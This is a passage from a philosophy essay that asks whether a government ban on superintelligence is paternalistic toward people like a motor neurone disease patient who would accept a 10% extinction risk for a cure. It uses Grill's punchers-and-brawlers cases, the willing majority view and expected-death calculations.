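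Real voters would also have their own estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who go to such a talk are hardly typical. But a 10% risk would be lower than someone with that estimate expected, and it might shock someone who had never worried about AI.

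### Public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Even unanimous scientific agreement that it was safe would not be enough without public support.

The statement doesn't define strong buy-in, and a survey could measure it only in part. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. That is a good sample for estimating opinion, but even if all 2,000 respondents had accepted a gamble, they would have waived only their own claims.

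*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) offers a stricter standard for buy-in than majority support. It proposes that society should withhold its consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. Suppose 60% of voters would accept an immediate launch and 90% would accept a launch after ten years of safety research. If the later launch counts as clearly better, society has not consented to the immediate one, even though a majority would accept it.

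The later launch would still have to pass the test about minorities. Its supporters would have to explain what share of the danger would be proportionate to impose on the 10% who have refused to accept any of it.

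## Judging whether restraining the willing is paternalism

Suppose a government bans superintelligence, and Maria, who has motor neurone disease, objects. She has read and understands the estimates, and nobody has deceived or pressured her. She thinks the chance of a cure is worth a 10% risk of extinction. The ban denies her that gamble, but it also makes her safer from AI. She might well ask why the government should protect her from a risk she accepts.

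Her complaint has the usual elements of paternalism: somebody interferes with her, she benefits, and she objects. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, argues that the benefit must also come from interfering with *her*. Someone who escapes a beating because the police arrest the attacker benefits from interference with the attacker, not with themselves.

### Punchers and brawlers

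Grill imagines three people, each of whom wants to throw a punch at one of the others: A is after B, B is after C, and C is after A. A fourth person separates them, so each loses the chance to throw a punch and escapes one. All three may be angry, since each might gladly take a punch in order to land one. But Grill doesn't think the fourth person has treated them paternalistically. A escapes a punch because the fourth person held C back, and holding A back did A no good, assuming that it doesn't hurt to throw a punch.

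Next, Grill imagines two supporters of rival sports clubs who both want a street fight and take pride in fighting for their team. We could again say that whoever separates them restrains each for the sake of the other. Grill finds that much less plausible here, because both want the fight and the danger is part of what they are proud of. Stopping the fight is paternalism if it keeps each of them, for their own good, from doing what they want.

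Grill separates the cases by whether a person wants the risk, for its own sake or as an essential part of something else, or only accepts it in order to get something else. The number of people doesn't separate them, so two people who each want to hit the other, and merely put up with being hit back, belong with the three punchers.

Brawlers can be hard to tell from punchers. Grill says at one point that the brawlers consider the risk "a fair price" for the thrill and the recognition, which makes them sound like punchers. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a safe version of the fight. A puncher would be delighted to hit someone without being hit, but a brawler would see no glory in a fight where nobody could get hurt.

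The distinction also matters only when the danger comes from another person. A climber may accept the danger of a fall only for the sake of the view, but the only way to protect her from it is to stop her climbing, so stopping her for her own good is paternalism.

### Three people who object to the ban

Maria would be overjoyed to have the cure without the danger, so she accepts the risk of extinction only because it comes with the cure. The danger comes from the developers, whom the ban restrains. On Grill's analysis, then, the ban protects her from them rather than from herself.

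But Maria differs from the punchers because her cure and the danger to her would come from the same system, so the law can't remove the danger without removing the hope of a cure. A's wish to hit B doesn't depend on C's punch, so in principle the fourth person could stop C and leave A free. Grill accepts that a ban on selling drugs interferes with buyers as well as sellers, and quotes Mill, who objected to such restrictions on behalf of the buyer. If the AI threatened only Maria, a law that kept it from her for her own good would surely be paternalistic, however much she would have preferred a safe cure. So the fact that she accepts the risk only for the sake of the cure doesn't settle her case. We also need to know whose good the government cites to justify the ban.

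Viktor values the gamble itself. He thinks it would be magnificent for humanity to risk everything at once, and a guaranteed utopia would bore him. He is like the brawlers, and a government that stopped the launch for his sake would be treating him paternalistically.

Ines cares about neither the cure nor the gamble, but she doesn't want anyone to guard her. Grill cites the philosopher Danny Scoccia, who notes that some people are "committed to an extreme ideal of self-reliance". They may even object when somebody restrains their attackers, because they want to defend themselves. Grill counts protecting such people for their own good as paternalism, since they value being unprotected, and risk is an essential part of that.

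But Ines can refuse protection only for herself. Grill imagines that everybody opposes a law against harming people without their consent. Whether the law involves paternalism depends on whether people want to be unprotected themselves or want *others* to be unprotected. A developer who praises self-reliance because he wants to be free to launch wants others to be unprotected.

### One ban, different people

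Grill concludes that we should ask whether an interference with a particular person is paternalistic, rather than whether a whole law is. Suppose someone removes the sleeping pills from a shared home to protect a suicidal housemate. Another housemate, who just sleeps badly, loses the pills too. Removing them is paternalistic towards the first housemate but only "a sort of collateral damage" to the other. Similarly, most customers welcome a law against selling unsafe chainsaws, but the law is paternalistic towards a libertarian who wanted to buy one.

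If a legislature defended a ban on superintelligence as good for everyone, including objectors, the ban would be paternalistic towards Viktor and Ines. It would also be paternalistic towards a developer who is willing to die, because the danger to the developer comes partly from their own act. It would not be paternalistic towards a nurse who is frightened of AI and welcomes the ban. The philosopher Joel Feinberg considered judging paternalism person by person in this way and thought it unnecessary, but it is hard to see how else to describe a rule that affects eight billion people who want different things.

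The lawmakers will want different things too. One may vote for the ban to save reckless enthusiasts from themselves, another to protect children, and a third to please the party. *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* (Grill, 2015) proposes that we stop sorting laws into paternalistic and non-paternalistic ones. Instead, someone who objects to paternalism on principle should not count the good of the person whose liberty we restrict as a reason for the restriction, but should count all other reasons as usual.

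This fits Mill, whose principle also limits the reasons for interfering, not the kinds of action that may be interfered with. Saunders concludes that society may sometimes restrain even people who consent, if that is necessary to protect others. For instance, some people might genuinely consent to being maimed, but if a court can't reliably tell whether consent is genuine, the state may be justified in forbidding maiming altogether. A government that bans the AI gamble has a stronger reason, because even if it could identify every willing person, it couldn't let them take the risk without exposing everyone else to it.

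### When a majority is willing

In the 1980s several philosophers gave a simpler answer, which Grill calls the willing majority view. On this view, a rule that restricts and benefits everyone in a group is not paternalistic if lawmakers adopt it for the sake of a majority who consent to it, though it may be unfair to the rest.

*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* traces the view through Richard Arneson, Gerald Dworkin and Feinberg. Arneson discusses laws against duelling. A man who would accept a challenge to save his honour may still prefer never to face one, so he has reason to welcome a law that spares him the choice. Dworkin discusses fluoridating drinking water, which a majority wants for the sake of its own teeth. Feinberg generalises the point and adds that such a rule can be unwise or unfair without being paternalistic. The view also fits the definition in Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*,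 which requires the reasons for interfering to refer "exclusively" to the good of the person coerced.

If 60% of people wanted a ban on superintelligence for their own safety, the willing majority view would imply that the ban wasn't paternalistic towards Maria, Viktor or Ines. That is roughly right if the lawmakers were thinking only of the 60%. But Grill has several objections to the view.

One problem with this view is that it relies on the lawmakers' motives. A politician might support a good law to win a bet, but that motive has no bearing on whether the law is justified. The view also assumes that a law has a single purpose, to benefit either the people who consent or the people who don't. Lawmakers should ask how much weight each group deserves, and they can't do that if they have to pick one group at the start.

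Another objection is that the view neglects the minority's liberty. Arneson and Feinberg accept that the rule may be unfair to the minority, but they don't mention that it restricts people against their will. Grill quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, who says that for a libertarian the minority's autonomy is "a right, not a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim".

A majority can also want a rule that barely benefits it. Suppose a ban on a rare and dangerous drug slightly reduces the majority's already tiny chance of encountering the drug, and the majority supports the ban for that reason. A small minority at high risk of addiction opposes the ban but gets nearly all the benefit. On plausible versions of the willing majority view, this ban isn't paternalistic, which is hard to believe. It is just as hard to believe when the majority are altruists who support a ban purely for the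 minority's own good.

The view covers only rules that the majority accepts, so it doesn't apply to a ban on a risk that the majority wants. Grill considers extending it, so that a rule counts as paternalistic if it is paternalistic towards most people, but finds the 50% line arbitrary. The extension wouldn't protect the launch anyway. If 60% of people wanted the gamble, a government could still ban it for the sake of the other 40%, not to protect the majority from themselves.

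Applying the view to the launch would hardly help a developer. It may be true that if most people accept the gamble and the company launches for their sake, the launch isn't paternalistic towards the people who refuse. But the refusers' main complaint is that somebody is endangering their lives without their consent. The victim of a drunk driver can make the same complaint, although drunk driving isn't paternalistic.

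### Striking the willing from the list

A better test doesn't require us to count majorities or read lawmakers' minds:

1. List everyone the ban would protect.
2. Strike out, all at once, every competent person who understands the risk and freely accepts it or refuses protection from it.
3. Ask whether protecting the people who are left would be enough to justify the ban.

If it would, the case for the ban doesn't depend on protecting anyone from themselves, but if it wouldn't, the ban's supporters are appealing to the good of people who don't want to be protected. The test applies in the same way to Maria, Viktor and Ines, so it doesn't require knowing whether a given enthusiast sees the danger as a drawback or as part of the fun.

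The test resembles part of a definition by the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, which Grill discusses. On this definition, a policy is paternalistic towards a person A only if, among other things, it "cannot be fully justified without counting its benefits to A in its favor". Grill points out a problem with applying this to one person at a time. Suppose a state forbids 100 willing smokers to smoke, purely for their health. If we leave out the benefits to any one of them, the benefits to the other 99 are still enough to justify the policy, so it isn't paternalistic towards that person. The same is true of each smoker, so the policy is paternalistic towards nobody, which is absurd. To avoid this, we have to leave out the benefits to all the willing together, and then nothing is left to justify the policy.

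A case for restraint can also fail when a few people are left after we exclude the willing. A boxing match carries a slight risk to spectators, since a boxer might fall through the ropes. But if we leave out the risk to the boxers, the risk to spectators is far too small to justify banning the sport. Anyone who still wants a ban probably wants it for the boxers' own good.

Suppose 40% of humanity, or 3.2 billion people, accepts the AI gamble. Excluding them from the count leaves 4.8 billion people. A 10% risk of extinction means 480 million expected deaths among those remaining, and a 1% risk means 48 million. Governments restrict dangerous activities to prevent far fewer deaths than that, so the case for restraint would remain very strong.

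Forty per cent is also a generous assumption. Children can't give the required consent, so about 58% of the world's roughly 5.5 billion adults would have to accept to reach 3.2 billion. Even if every adult accepted, about 2.5 billion children would be left on the list, and a 10% risk would mean 250 million expected deaths among them.

The best argument for not counting the willing when justifying a ban comes from Jonathan Parry's example of the pacifists in the lift, who could refuse rescue for themselves but not for anyone else. In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Parry also considers a rescuer who claims to care only about preventing injustice, not about the victim's welfare. He grants that this rescuer may not be acting paternalistically but argues that they still need a strong enough reason that doesn't depend on the victim's good. Likewise, a government can't justify a ban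 just by saying that it has no interest in protecting Maria, and must instead cite the risk to the other 4.8 billion people.

The test therefore can't show that the lawmakers have no paternalistic motives. Some of them may regard Viktor as a fool who needs saving, and he may rightly find that insulting. De Marneffe makes a related criticism of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who defines paternalism by its motives but defends certain laws with other justifications. A good justification doesn't change anybody's motives, but it does mean that Viktor can't defeat the ban by showing that some of its supporters look down on him.

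Not everyone agrees that we should disregard the good of the willing. *Paternalism and Exclusion* argues that we should weigh a person's good against their autonomy, instead of excluding it whenever they competently refuse help. It borrows Arneson's case of Tom, a competent young man who wants to end his life over a passing disappointment, such as losing a job to a rival, and who knows he will probably change his mind. If his refusal excluded his own good, it seems that nobody could justify stopping him for his own sake, which is very hard to accept.

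Perhaps Tom's case shows only that we should be slow to treat such a refusal as valid. But if the argument is right, the safety of the 3.2 billion willing people would count for something, and the case for a ban would be stronger than it is under the test. A ban that passes the test without counting the willing would still pass if we also counted their safety.

### What the willing are owed

Even if the government doesn't count Maria among the people the ban protects, the ban can still hurt her. If superintelligence would have cured her, she dies because of the ban. The government can't offset that loss by citing her greater safety from AI, because it has agreed not to count her safety.

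In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent*, Bowen reaches a similar conclusion about wars to rescue people from their own governments. Bowen argues that if people refuse an intervention meant to help them, the interveners should treat any risk to those people like a risk to bystanders who gain nothing from the intervention. Maria is in that position. The ban burdens her for other people's benefit, and its supporters should acknowledge this.

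She also differs from the developers, whom the ban restrains because they would endanger others. She is much more like the housemate who sleeps badly, since merely hoping for a cure harms nobody. Grill says that when an interference falls on someone who is doing nothing wrong, we must count it as a negative, even if it isn't paternalistic.

That loss can change the result. If superintelligence would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed, counting everyone's safety. If 40% of people are willing and only the safety of the other 4.8 billion counts, the delay would still allow 62 million deaths, so it would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points. A cut of two points would be enough, since it would prevent 96 million expected deaths among the unwilling, but a cut of one point would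 prevent only 48 million.

This calculation makes two assumptions that favor the launch: that it would immediately end all death, and that failing to cure people is equivalent to killing them. But it shows how respecting the choices of the willing can make a delay harder to justify, even when the delay isn't paternalistic towards them.

Under Mill's principle, a launch that endangers unwilling people falls outside the self-regarding sphere, so society may consider interfering, but it doesn't follow that it should. Saunders says that the harm principle frames how we think about justification but doesn't usually settle it, and that we still have to balance the harm prevented against the loss of liberty. Suppose a launch carried only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and 40% of people were willing to take it. The risk would amount to 4,800 expected deaths among the unwilling. Delaying the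 launch by a year to remove that risk wouldn't be paternalistic, but the delay would be very hard to defend if the launch really would end all disease and ageing.

How much the ban takes away also depends on how lawmakers write it. Saunders prefers a more targeted restriction to a broader one when the targeted one is enough. A law against all AI research in medicine would take far more from Maria than a law against systems that could escape human control, and might make the unwilling hardly any safer. If narrower systems could look for a treatment for her disease without endangering everyone, a government that banned them too would need a justification other than protecting the 4.8 billion people on the list.
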